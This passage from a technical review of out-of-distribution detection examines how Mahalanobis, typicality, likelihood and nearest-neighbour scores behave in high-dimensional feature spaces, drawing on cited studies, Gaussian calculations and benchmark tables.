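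Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, reached the same conclusion by simulation. They placed an outlier two standard deviations from the mean in every dimension of a Gaussian sample, and it stood out more as they added dimensions. Its squared distance exceeds the ID average by 6.7 standard deviations in 10 dimensions and by 21 in 100. They then kept 100 dimensions but shifted the outlier in only some of them, drawing its other values from the ID data. With five relevant dimensions, its squared distance exceeds the ID average by only about one standard deviation on average, as do the squared distances of many ordinary points.

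They conclude that the main problem is irrelevant dimensions, which hide outliers, rather than the concentration of distances in itself. They add that different outliers may need different dimensions, so no single set of dimensions chosen in advance suits all of them.

### Choosing directions with the outliers in hand

Li and colleagues measured this loss on two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), all trained on ImageNet. The outliers came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set of pictures from a larger version of ImageNet, in classes that do not overlap with the 1,000 training classes.

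For each network and outlier set, they trained a linear classifier to tell ID features from OOD features and tested it on held-out examples of both. They call this classifier the oracle because it learns from outliers that a real detector would not have. In the Gaussian model, the oracle corresponds to projecting onto the known direction. They used the gap between its AUROC and 100% to estimate how much the two groups overlap in the feature space, and the gap was clear on the harder sets.

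They next gave the Mahalanobis score a smaller advantage. They ran PCA on the ID and OOD features together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, and chose the number that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The features therefore contained much more information about the outliers than the ordinary Mahalanobis score used.

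The chosen directions did not help detect other outliers. For ViT-S/16, the first 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. Methods for identifying irrelevant directions from ID data alone, such as relative Mahalanobis distance, improved little on the plain score for the transformers and sometimes did worse.

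Larger networks narrowed the gap but did not close it. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, up to the largest DINOv2 network, using ImageNet-OOD as the outliers. Even for that network, the oracle's AUROC was below 95%, and the best of six standard detectors scored well below the oracle. Using OOD data to choose the components again recovered much of the difference.

The oracle is a linear classifier, so its shortfall is irreducible only for linear scores, although the paper describes it as irreducible for any method that uses the features. A linear classifier would fail to detect outliers with the same mean as the ID data and a 5% larger spread, for example, but squared distance detects them almost perfectly in 4,096 dimensions. The 10-point gain may also have more than one cause. Dropping the later components removes irrelevant directions, but it also removes low-variance directions,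 where errors in the estimated covariance distort a Mahalanobis score most. Running the same test with components computed from ID data alone would separate the two effects.

### Whether there is an easy fix

Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers trained only on ID data to detect outliers is fundamentally flawed, "with no easy fix". The Gaussian theory supports this as a claim about guarantees. If the shift can be in any direction, no reweighting of the features improves detection in every direction, and a better model of the ID data does not help. They also found that when they gradually replaced the estimated covariance of ResNet-50 features with the identity matrix, the Gaussian model fit the ID data less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

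The evidence does not fully support applying the claim to practice. The minimax result treats all directions alike, but real outliers are mostly photographs of other things, and their shifts may well be concentrated in some directions. If so, a weighting of directions learned from many kinds of outlier could help detect new kinds. The transfer test does not rule this out, because it chose directions using a single outlier set and discarded all other directions. A detector that kept those directions but gave them less weight would be better able to detect a different kind of outlier.

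In their own experiments, training a network on some outliers helped it detect only some others. In one, a network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, foreign class. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. In another, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a broad collection of other photographs. Detection improved on most of the outlier sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The training also reduced the network's accuracy on altered versions of the familiar classes by more than 10%.

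## Outliers that lie closer to the centre than the training data

In the single-class model, a shifted outlier becomes hard to tell from ID inputs in high dimensions, but on average it never looks more normal than they do. Outliers with the same mean as the ID data but a smaller spread do look more normal, because they lie closer to the centre than the training data. A detector that flags only large distances therefore accepts nearly all of them.

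### A smaller spread

Suppose ID vectors follow $\mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$ and outliers follow $\mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I_d)$ with $s$ below 1. Outliers are then distributed like ID vectors scaled by $s$, so the mean and standard deviation of their norms are also scaled by $s$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $s = 0.9$, outlier norms have a mean of about 28.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.64, compared with about 31.6 and 0.71 for ID norms.

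The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID inputs, is a norm of 32.8. An outlier would have to be almost seven standard deviations longer than the average outlier to exceed it, so FPR95 is 100%. A threshold on density does equally badly, because the density of a standard Gaussian falls as the norm grows. AUROC is 0.04%, so reversing the score would give an almost perfect detector.

A two-sided test flags norms that are too small or too large. If it accepts the middle 95% of ID norms, from 30.2 to 33.0, it misses only 0.3% of the outliers.

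| Dimension $d$ | AUROC, one-sided | FPR95, one-sided | FPR95, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 98.8% | 94% |
| 100 | 15% | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 100% | 0.3% |

The gap between the typical norms of the training data and the outliers is $(1-s)\sqrt d$, which grows with dimension, while the spread of the norms hardly changes. Norm concentration therefore helps a detector that flags both unusually small and unusually large norms, but causes one that flags only large norms to miss these outliers.

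If it were known that the outliers vary less than the ID data, the best test would flag only short vectors. The log of the ratio of outlier density to ID density is a constant plus

$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{1}{s^2}\right)\lVert x\rVert^2$$

which falls as the norm grows when $s$ is below 1 and rises when $s$ is above 1. A two-sided test covers both cases by dividing its false alarms between them.

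### Shifted outliers pass a two-sided test

The two-sided test does worse than the one-sided test on outliers whose mean has shifted. At a separation of 5 in 1,000 dimensions, it has an FPR95 of about 91% and an AUROC of about 55%, compared with 86% and 65% for the one-sided test. This is because half of its false alarms come from flagging short vectors, which are rarer among these outliers than among ID inputs. In 4,096 dimensions, the two-sided test misses 94% of the outliers.

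A shift and a smaller spread can also cancel. An outlier from $\mathcal{N}(\mu, s^2 I_d)$ has an average squared norm of $s^2 d + r^2$, which equals the ID average $d$ when

$$r^2 = (1 - s^2)\,d$$

With $s = 0.9$ in 1,000 dimensions, outliers and ID inputs have the same mean squared norm at a separation of 13.8. The standard deviations of the squared norms are also almost the same, 43.9 for outliers and 44.7 for ID inputs, so any test on the norm performs close to chance. A detector given the direction of the shift would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

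### Higher likelihood for foreign images

Something similar happens with generative models, which learn a probability density for images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the image generator Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the density, or likelihood, that it gave to other images. The values for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, were higher than those for CIFAR-10, although the researchers had expected them to be low.

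A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN images, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which corresponds to a density about $2^{3300}$ times as high for SVHN. Two other kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 also gave SVHN the higher likelihood, but a Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN.

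This is a paradox because a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number. Similarly, samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never fall near its densest point.

A plain Gaussian model of the pixels is enough to reproduce the reversal. Wang and colleagues fitted one to CIFAR-10 and used its density to detect SVHN, which gave an AUROC of 2%, so the SVHN images lay closer to the CIFAR-10 mean in Mahalanobis distance than CIFAR-10 images did. A two-sided test raised the AUROC to 76%. It would have reached about 96% if both groups' scores had been normal with equal spread, so the actual scores fit that assumption only partly.

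Glow is more complicated. It belongs to a class of models called normalizing flows, which turn an image $x$ into a vector $z$ of the same length through an invertible network. Training pushes these latent vectors towards a standard Gaussian, and the likelihood has two parts:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second part, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around the image. In the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, Nalisnick and colleagues found that $\log p(z)$ was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, so the SVHN images were not closer to the latent centre. The volume term was much higher for SVHN and caused the reversal. But the reversal persisted in a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, where a higher likelihood can only come from a shorter latent vector, as in the Gaussian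 example.

The paradox is rare outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a normalizing flow on 47 datasets of ordinary tables, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its likelihood had an average AUROC of 86%, the highest of the 14 methods compared. They attribute this to the lower dimension and the weaker correlations between columns. Dimension also matters in the Gaussian example, where the reversal at $s = 0.9$ is much milder in 10 dimensions than in 1,000. Kim, Phee and Yoon count a reversal as the paradox only if most other detectors do clearly better. This excludes some reversals, such as the one on a dataset where the flow and most of the other methods had AUROCs below 50%.

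### The typicality test

In their 2019 paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that a detector should check whether inputs belong to the model's typical set, where the information content $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average, the entropy. Their test takes a batch of $M$ images and works as follows:

1. Average $-\log p(x)$ over the training images to get an estimate $\hat H$ of the entropy.
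2. Draw 50 batches of $M$ images, with replacement, from ID images held out of training. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average of $-\log p(x)$ and $\hat H$.
3. Set the threshold $\epsilon$ at the 99th percentile of these differences.
4. Flag a new batch $x_1, \dots, x_M$ if

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H\right| > \epsilon$$

For one input and a standard Gaussian, this is the two-sided test on the norm.

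The table shows the share of out-of-distribution batches that the test flagged when used with Glow. The test flagged at most 2% of in-distribution batches. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and NotMNIST contains letters.

| Training data | Outliers | $M = 2$ | $M = 10$ | $M = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
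| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Batch size matters so much because the likelihood varies widely from one ID image to the next. A single house-number image has the same likelihood as some CIFAR-10 images. Averaging over $M$ images divides the spread of the averages by $\sqrt M$ but leaves the gap between the two groups' means unchanged.

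In the Gaussian model, large enough batches reveal even a shifted mean. At a separation of $r = 5$ in 4,096 dimensions, averaging the squared norms of about 100 outliers gives a two-sided test an AUROC of 95%. Averaging the vectors themselves needs only about nine outliers, but they must all shift in the same direction. Averaging the squared norms works whatever the directions, because each shift adds $r^2$ to the squared norm on average. Neither method helps a user who has to judge one image at a time.

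Larger batches do not help if the two groups have the same average likelihood. With a PixelCNN, a model that generates images pixel by pixel, trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size in the table. For a Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CIFAR images were closer to the estimated entropy than new portraits were. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches at $M = 150$. Distributions with different typical sets can have the same average likelihood, as in the example above, where a shift and a smaller spread cancel. Nalisnick and colleagues assume otherwise in their proof that the test eventually catches a foreign distribution unless its typical set lies inside the model's.

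### Typical sets of less simple distributions

Wang and colleagues object that the typical set is hard to identify except in simple cases, such as distributions with independent coordinates. For images in general, the information content is not guaranteed to concentrate near its average.

A one-input test can then fail badly, as it does for the Gaussian vector with a random scale described earlier. In 1,000 dimensions, each ID vector is equally likely to have a norm near 22.4 or near 38.7. The information content of the shorter vectors is about 275 below the entropy, and that of the longer ones is about 275 above it. An input with a norm of 27.8 has information content equal to the entropy, although practically no ID input has that norm. The test would therefore rate it as more typical than every ID input.

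A flow could in principle avoid this by turning the data into a true standard Gaussian, whose typical set is known, and then testing the norm of the latent vector. Wang and colleagues point out that this requires a very accurate model, perhaps much more accurate than one that generates convincing pictures.

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, show another way the latent test can fail. In flows trained on CIFAR-10, the latent norms of ID images were close to $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55.4$, as the theory predicts, but so were the norms of SVHN images. The test's AUROC on SVHN was 48%.

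They attribute this to the simplicity of the SVHN house-number images. To vary simplicity directly, they blurred CIFAR-10 images or added noise to them, and measured complexity by how well each image compressed. In all five types of flow they tested, simpler images had a higher latent density, which for a Gaussian latent space means a shorter vector. They suggest that SVHN images would lie outside the shell because they differ from the training data, but that their simplicity moves them inwards and, by coincidence, onto the shell. The two effects cancel, as a shift and a smaller spread do. Still simpler images fall inside the shell, and the test detects them, with an AUROC of 99.97% for nearly uniform patches.

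The link between simplicity and latent density is well supported, but the claim about where SVHN would lie if its images were less simple is hard to test. Treating complexity as a separate variable helped detection. A detector fitted to both complexity and latent density had an AUROC of 91% on SVHN with Glow and 94% with another flow.

### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that density-based tests can fail even with a perfect density model. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an input, so it should not change whether the input counts as an outlier. But it changes the density, which falls where the new coordinates spread points apart and rises where they bring points together.

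For example, one can replace a standard normal variable $x$ with $\Phi(x)$, the share of the distribution below $x$. The new variable is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. A value six standard deviations from the original mean then has the same density as the mean, and both a density threshold and a typicality test accept every input.

Le Lan and Dinh prove two stronger results. With a suitable change of coordinates, the density can match almost any positive score, including one that ranks outliers above ID inputs. In two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates swaps the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if a flow's latent vectors are perfectly Gaussian, the right images are not guaranteed to lie in the shell.

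The disagreement between density and typicality depends partly on the choice of coordinates. In ordinary coordinates, a standard high-dimensional Gaussian is densest at the origin. The density of the vector's norm, however, peaks near $\sqrt d$, so a threshold on that density becomes a two-sided test, which rejects norms that are too small as well as those that are too large.

These proofs rule out a guarantee, but they do not show that any particular representation will fail. A linear change of coordinates preserves density rankings because it multiplies every density by the same factor. The constructions that reverse a ranking deliberately stretch space unevenly. However, image processing also changes pixel values unevenly, and people choose it without outlier detection in mind.

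The ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. But using a ratio requires specifying a second distribution, which amounts to a guess about the outliers. The test for short vectors above, for example, is optimal only because it assumes that outliers have a smaller spread.

### High density with almost no probability

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that a model can give a region very high density and still almost never generate samples from it, if the region is thin enough.

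They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main one has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other has a small weight $\delta$ and is wide in only one direction. The density at its centre, relative to that at the centre of the main one, is about

$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ and a weight of one in a million, the rare component is a thousand times as dense at its centre but produces only one sample in a million.

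The local intrinsic dimension of a point is the number of directions in which the model's distribution extends around it. Simple images vary in fewer ways, so they can have a high density and a low local dimension. This explains why the paradox occurs with outliers that are simpler than the training images but not with more complex ones. If more complex outliers had a high density, they would fill enough volume for the model to generate them.

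The resulting detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its local dimension both exceed their thresholds. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local dimension from the matrix of derivatives of the map from latent vector to image, counting the directions that the matrix does not shrink almost to zero. They set the cut-off using training images alone. The table gives AUROC for a flow and for a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise.

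| Model | Training data | Outliers | Likelihood alone | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3% | 93.6% |
| Flow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | 65.5% |
| Flow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3% | 95.1% |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.4% | 94.4% |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 36.0% | 64.8% |

The figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic. For a detector with two thresholds, many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the calculation uses the pair that catches the most outliers. A real user would have to choose a pair without seeing the outliers. The improvement on SVHN is too large for this alone to be a plausible explanation, but the weaker results on CelebA are less certain.

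The geometric account does not explain why a model assigns density to these particular foreign images. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that flows mainly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many unrelated images share. Li and colleagues found the same failure in a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet, so it persists in newer generators.

### Testing more than the norm

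A test on the norm reduces thousands of latent numbers to one. Wang and colleagues instead apply a transformation that removes correlations between these numbers for ID images, then check whether a new image's numbers are still correlated. This catches the vectors that repeat the same two coordinates, even though their norms are always typical. With the Gaussian pixel model, it achieved an AUROC of 95% on SVHN, compared with 76% for the two-sided test. The success of such a simple method also suggests that these benchmarks can be solved without recognising what is in the pictures.

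*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) applies a similar idea to a newer type of flow. If an image is ID and the flow is accurate, the 3,072 entries of its latent vector should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic compares the entries with that distribution, another tests for regular patterns among them, and the detector uses whichever statistic is more unusual. The table gives AUROC for single images.

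| Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% | 67.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 65.6% | 98.6% |

Typicality did better than likelihood only in the two pairs where likelihood was reversed. This qualifies the claim in *LACToS* (2026), which uses typicality to find anomalies within parts of an image, that typicality detects foreign images better than likelihood, especially in high dimensions. In the first pair, the images that scored as most foreign under typicality were CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds. The new test also has trouble with plain backgrounds, because the flow does not turn such images into proper Gaussian noise even when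 they are ID.

Whether the new test can detect a shifted mean depends on the direction of the shift. If a separation of 5 raises each of 4,096 entries by 0.08, their average is five standard errors from zero, which the test should detect. But if a shift of the same size raises some entries and lowers others at random, the entries still look almost exactly like independent standard normal draws.

Some new methods still rely on the norm. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures typicality with a diffusion model, which learns the gradient of the log density. The statistic is the squared length of this gradient divided by the curvature of the log density. For a standard Gaussian, the gradient is $-x$ and the curvature is $d$, so the statistic is $\lVert x\rVert^2/d$, which depends on $x$ only through its norm. For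 other distributions, its typical value has to be found experimentally.

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, instead changes the images before the flow scores them. The method compares each image with stored ID examples and distorts it more strongly the less it resembles them, which lowers the likelihood of OOD images below that of ID images. This order remains correct even if the flow receives only noise in place of the image, so in that case the information that separates ID from OOD images must come from the comparison with stored examples.

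## Nearest-neighbour distances in high dimensions

The k-NN detector does not assume that features are Gaussian, but on Gaussian features it has the same weakness as squared distance. If the training data vary equally in every direction, the k-NN score depends almost entirely on the length of the test vector, so a shift of fixed size becomes harder to distinguish from noise as the dimension grows. The nearest and farthest neighbours also become almost equally distant. Papers on k-NN detection often attribute poor results to this loss of contrast, but it does not by itself make outliers harder to detect.

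### The loss of contrast

Let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the distances from a query point to the nearest and farthest of $n$ data points. The contrast is $(D_{\max} - D_{\min})/D_{\min}$. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), proved that it vanishes as the dimension grows if the distance $D$ from a random query to a random data point satisfies

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D^p)}{\mathbb{E}[D^p]^2} \to 0$$

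for some $p > 0$. Under this condition, the probability that $D_{\max} \le (1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}$ tends to 1 for every $\varepsilon > 0$. The theorem also requires a fixed $n$ and a query that is independent of the data. The proof divides each $D^p$ by its mean. The condition makes all $n$ ratios tend to 1, so the smallest and the largest do too.

Independent coordinates with the same distribution meet the condition if their moments are finite. Some less regular data also meet it, such as points on the surface of a cube, or coordinates that are all correlated and whose variance increases from one coordinate to the next. In a simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about $10^7$ times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

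The table shows the same effect for a typical query and 10,000 samples from a standard Gaussian. In 1,000 dimensions, the distances are about 44.7 with a spread of just under 1.

| Dimension $d$ | Nearest | Farthest | Farthest minus nearest | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 6.4 | about 4 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 17.5 | 6.6 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 41.4 | 48.1 | 6.7 | 0.16 |
| 4,096 | 87.2 | 93.8 | 6.7 | 0.08 |

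More data would restore the contrast only in principle. In 1,000 dimensions, a dataset would need more than $10^{160}$ samples to be likely to contain one at half the usual distance from a typical query.

### Why low contrast need not hurt detection

The difference between the farthest and nearest distances hardly changes down the table. The contrast ratio falls because all distances get longer. The detector compares an input's score with the scores of ID inputs in the same space and never uses the contrast ratio.

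An outlier can therefore become easier to detect even as contrast vanishes. In one simulation, Zimek and colleagues shift the outlier in every dimension. Its typical distance to an ID sample exceeds the typical distance between two ID samples by 2.6 in 10 dimensions and by 26 in 1,000, while the spread of these distances stays near 1.

Zimek and colleagues also point out that distances can rank points well even when the distances themselves are hard to interpret. They warn against comparing distances between spaces of different dimension, but an OOD detector doesn't need to do this, because its threshold is set in the space where it is used.

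### The k-NN score follows the norm

Suppose the training vectors follow $\mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$, and consider a fixed test vector $x$. Its squared distance to a random training vector has mean $d + \lVert x\rVert^2$ and variance $2d + 4\lVert x\rVert^2$. Because the Gaussian looks the same from every direction, these distances depend on $x$ only through its norm. The k-NN score is approximately a low quantile of their distribution:

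$$s_{k\text{-NN}}(x)^2 \approx d + \lVert x\rVert^2 - z\,\sqrt{2d + 4\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

Here $z$ depends on the ratio $k/n$ and is about 3.1 for $k = 50$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the settings that Sun and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. In 1,000 dimensions, the 50th neighbour of a typical ID vector is about 42 away. Even the vector's nearest neighbours are farther from it than the centre of the data, which is 31.6 away.

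Two ID vectors with the same norm can have different scores because the training set happens to contain closer neighbours for one of them. This chance difference changes the squared score by about 3, while ordinary variation in the norm changes it by about 41. A shift of 5 raises it by about 23 on average. The k-NN score therefore has an AUROC of about 65% in 1,000 dimensions and 58% in 4,096, the same as squared distance to the centre. Both scores also miss outliers with a smaller spread.

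These figures are for raw feature vectors, whereas Sun and colleagues first scale each vector to length 1. In this model, scaling lowers AUROC to 50% for every shift, because the scaled training vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere and no position on the sphere is closer to them than any other. The scaled score works only if the feature vectors of different training classes point in distinct directions, as they usually do in a trained classifier.

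### Clusters and shared factors

Real features form clusters, and Beyer and colleagues identify clustered data as a case where neighbours remain meaningful. Suppose two Gaussian classes in 1,000 dimensions have means 20 apart. Samples from the same class are typically 44.7 apart and samples from different classes 49.0, a difference of about five times the spread. Almost all of a query's nearest neighbours therefore come from its own class. Within that class, though, the distances are still nearly equal, and the score again depends on how far the query lies from the class mean.

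The exception requires the query to fall inside a cluster. Beyer and colleagues note that otherwise, choosing the nearest cluster can become as meaningless as choosing the nearest point. Outliers often fall outside every cluster, but a detector only requires the nearest distance to be longer for outliers than for ID inputs, regardless of which cluster is nearest.

The distances to the nearest and farthest points also remain distinct when the data vary in only a few directions. In one simulation, Beyer and colleagues placed points on a plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions, and the distances behaved as they would in one or two dimensions.

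Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* (2009), proved the converse of the theorem. If the relative variance in the condition above does not tend to zero, the contrast does not vanish either, given a sample large enough for the mean of $D^p$ to lie between its smallest and largest values. They then looked for realistic data of this kind. In their simplest model, one hidden factor $y$ influences feature $i$ with strength $a_i$, and each feature has independent noise $\delta_i$:

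$$x_i = a_i\,y + \delta_i$$

The relative variance of the squared norm then tends to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y^2)}{\left(\mathbb{E}[y^2] + \dfrac{\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2]}{\sum_i a_i^2}\right)^{2}}$$

If $y$ is standard normal, every $a_i$ is 1 and the noise has variance 1, the limit is $2/(1+1)^2 = 0.5$, so distances keep their contrast in any dimension. If the factor affects only $\sqrt d$ of the features, the ratio of the sums grows without bound and the limit is zero. Distances therefore keep their contrast only if the structured part of the data grows at least as fast as the noise.

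Durrant and Kabán also argue that a large number of hidden factors does not by itself remove the contrast. In their simulation, the contrast persisted as they added independent factors. But they drew all the strengths at random between 0 and 3, so each factor moved all features in the same direction. About three-quarters of the structured variance then lies in one direction, which keeps the effective dimension low however many factors there are. Their analysis shows that the contrast does vanish when the factors are independent and their strengths form perpendicular vectors.

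High contrast does not guarantee good detection, because it may come from variation unrelated to outliers. With one strong factor in 1,000 dimensions, a query's neighbours are training vectors with a similar value of $y$. They still differ from the query in the other 999 directions, where the noise hides a shift of 5 as before.

### Hubs and antihubs

In high dimensions, a few data points are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call these points hubs. They define $N_k(x)$ as the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Its average is always $k$, but its distribution becomes very skewed in high dimensions. For 10,000 Gaussian samples and $k = 5$, they measured a skewness of 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0.

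Hubs arise from the same dependence on the norm. In 1,000 dimensions, a sample two standard deviations closer to the centre than average is about 1 unit closer to a typical other sample. This is small compared with the typical distance of 44.7, but larger than the spread of the distances from a given point. With 10,000 samples and $k = 5$, such a sample is among the five nearest neighbours of roughly 40 others, while a sample at the average distance from the centre is typically among those of at most one other. Few samples lie so close to the centre, so a hub is unusual for its own distribution even though a k-NN detector scores it as very familiar.

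Antihubs are points that are rarely or never among the nearest neighbours of other points. They lie far from the centre, and Radovanović and colleagues found that points with a low $N_k$ tend to have a high k-NN score. Distance-based scores therefore still distinguish some points clearly in high dimensions, contrary to the idea that all points become almost equally good outliers. This helps when looking for unusual members of a single dataset, but in OOD detection, antihubs drawn from the ID data cause false alarms.

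Hubness depends more on the effective dimension than on the number of coordinates. Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension. They also shuffled the values within each feature, which destroys the correlations between features without changing their number. For a set of handwritten digits with 216 features and an estimated intrinsic dimension of 8.5, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.8 to 5.5. In the real data, the hubs were usually close to the centre of their own cluster, which is consistent with applying the Gaussian calculation to each class separately.

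Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs in centred Gaussian data when they measured distance by angle. Scaling vectors to length 1 has the same effect, because it removes the differences in norm that create hubs. But it also removes any information the norm carries about outliers.

### A bound on the estimated density

Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, apply the result of Beyer and colleagues to k-NN detectors. They illustrate it with 50,000 points spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that contains ten of these points on average must have sides of length $\ell$, where

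$$\ell^{2048} = \frac{10}{50{,}000}, \qquad \ell \approx 0.9958$$

The smaller cube contains only 0.02% of the volume, the fraction used to choose $\ell$, so it does not cover the entire space, contrary to their conclusion. It does span almost the full range of each coordinate, so the ten neighbours need not resemble the query in any single feature. In Euclidean distance, the tenth neighbour is about 17.7 from a typical query, compared with an average of 18.5 for all points. The difference is small, but it does not determine what score an outlier would receive.

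Their theorem concerns density. If the $k$-th neighbour of $z$ is at distance $r_k$, then $k-1$ of the $N$ training points lie within a ball of that radius, which gives the estimate

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k-1}{N \cdot \text{volume of the ball of radius } r_k}$$

Ghosal and colleagues divide the feature space into a region where the true ID density is at least $\lambda$ and a region where it is lower, which they treat as OOD. Let $\Delta(m)$ be the difference between the average true densities in the two regions when the features have $m$ dimensions, and $\hat\Delta(m)$ the same difference for the estimated densities. Then

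$$\hat\Delta(m) \;\ge\; \Delta(m) - O\!\left(\Big(\frac kN\Big)^{1/m} + k^{-1/2}\right)$$

The proof starts from the true gap, adds and subtracts the estimated density in each region, and then applies a known bound on the average error of k-NN density estimates. As $m$ grows, $(k/N)^{1/m}$ rises towards 1. Ghosal and colleagues infer that if $\Delta(m)$ stays nearly constant, the estimated gap is likely to go to zero and the detector is likely to fail.

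The theorem does not support this inference because it gives only a lower bound on the gap. As the error term grows, this bound falls, but the actual gap may stay large. The proof also weights each point by the ID density when it averages, so its outliers are ID inputs that fall in the low-density region, not samples from another distribution.

A difference between average densities is a poor measure of detection because a few inputs can dominate the averages, as with the quantity $D$ in Morteza and Li's argument. The volume of a ball of radius $r_k$ in $m$ dimensions is proportional to $r_k^m$, so in 342 dimensions a 1% longer distance lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 30.

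### Training on the most relevant features

Ghosal and colleagues propose subspace nearest neighbour (SNN), which changes how the network is trained. An ordinary classifier computes the logit of class $c$ by multiplying each feature $h_j(x)$ by a weight $w_{c,j}$ and adding up all the products. SNN adds up only the $s$ largest products. In effect, each combination of class and input has its own mask, which keeps only the $s$ features that most favour that class. For example, a feature that responds to tails can count towards the class "dog" without counting towards "bird".

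Their main experiment used CIFAR-100 and a DenseNet with 342 features, and each mask kept a quarter of the features. They used images of random noise to choose this share and $k$, so the test outliers did not influence the choice. The table shows averages over six outlier sets.

| Features used for each class in training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary k-NN) | 47.21% | 85.27% |
| Most relevant quarter (SNN) | 31.25% | 90.76% |
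| Random quarter | 42.21% | 84.97% |
| Least relevant quarter | 63.96% | 80.82% |

SNN improved detection substantially without reducing classification accuracy, which was 75.6% compared with 75.1% for the ordinary network. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the improvement to a weaker curse of dimensionality, but their own comparisons count against this explanation, because the choice of features mattered far more than the number kept. When the mask kept the same number of features but chose the least relevant ones, detection was much worse than with no mask. Choosing features at random lowered FPR95 but did not improve AUROC.

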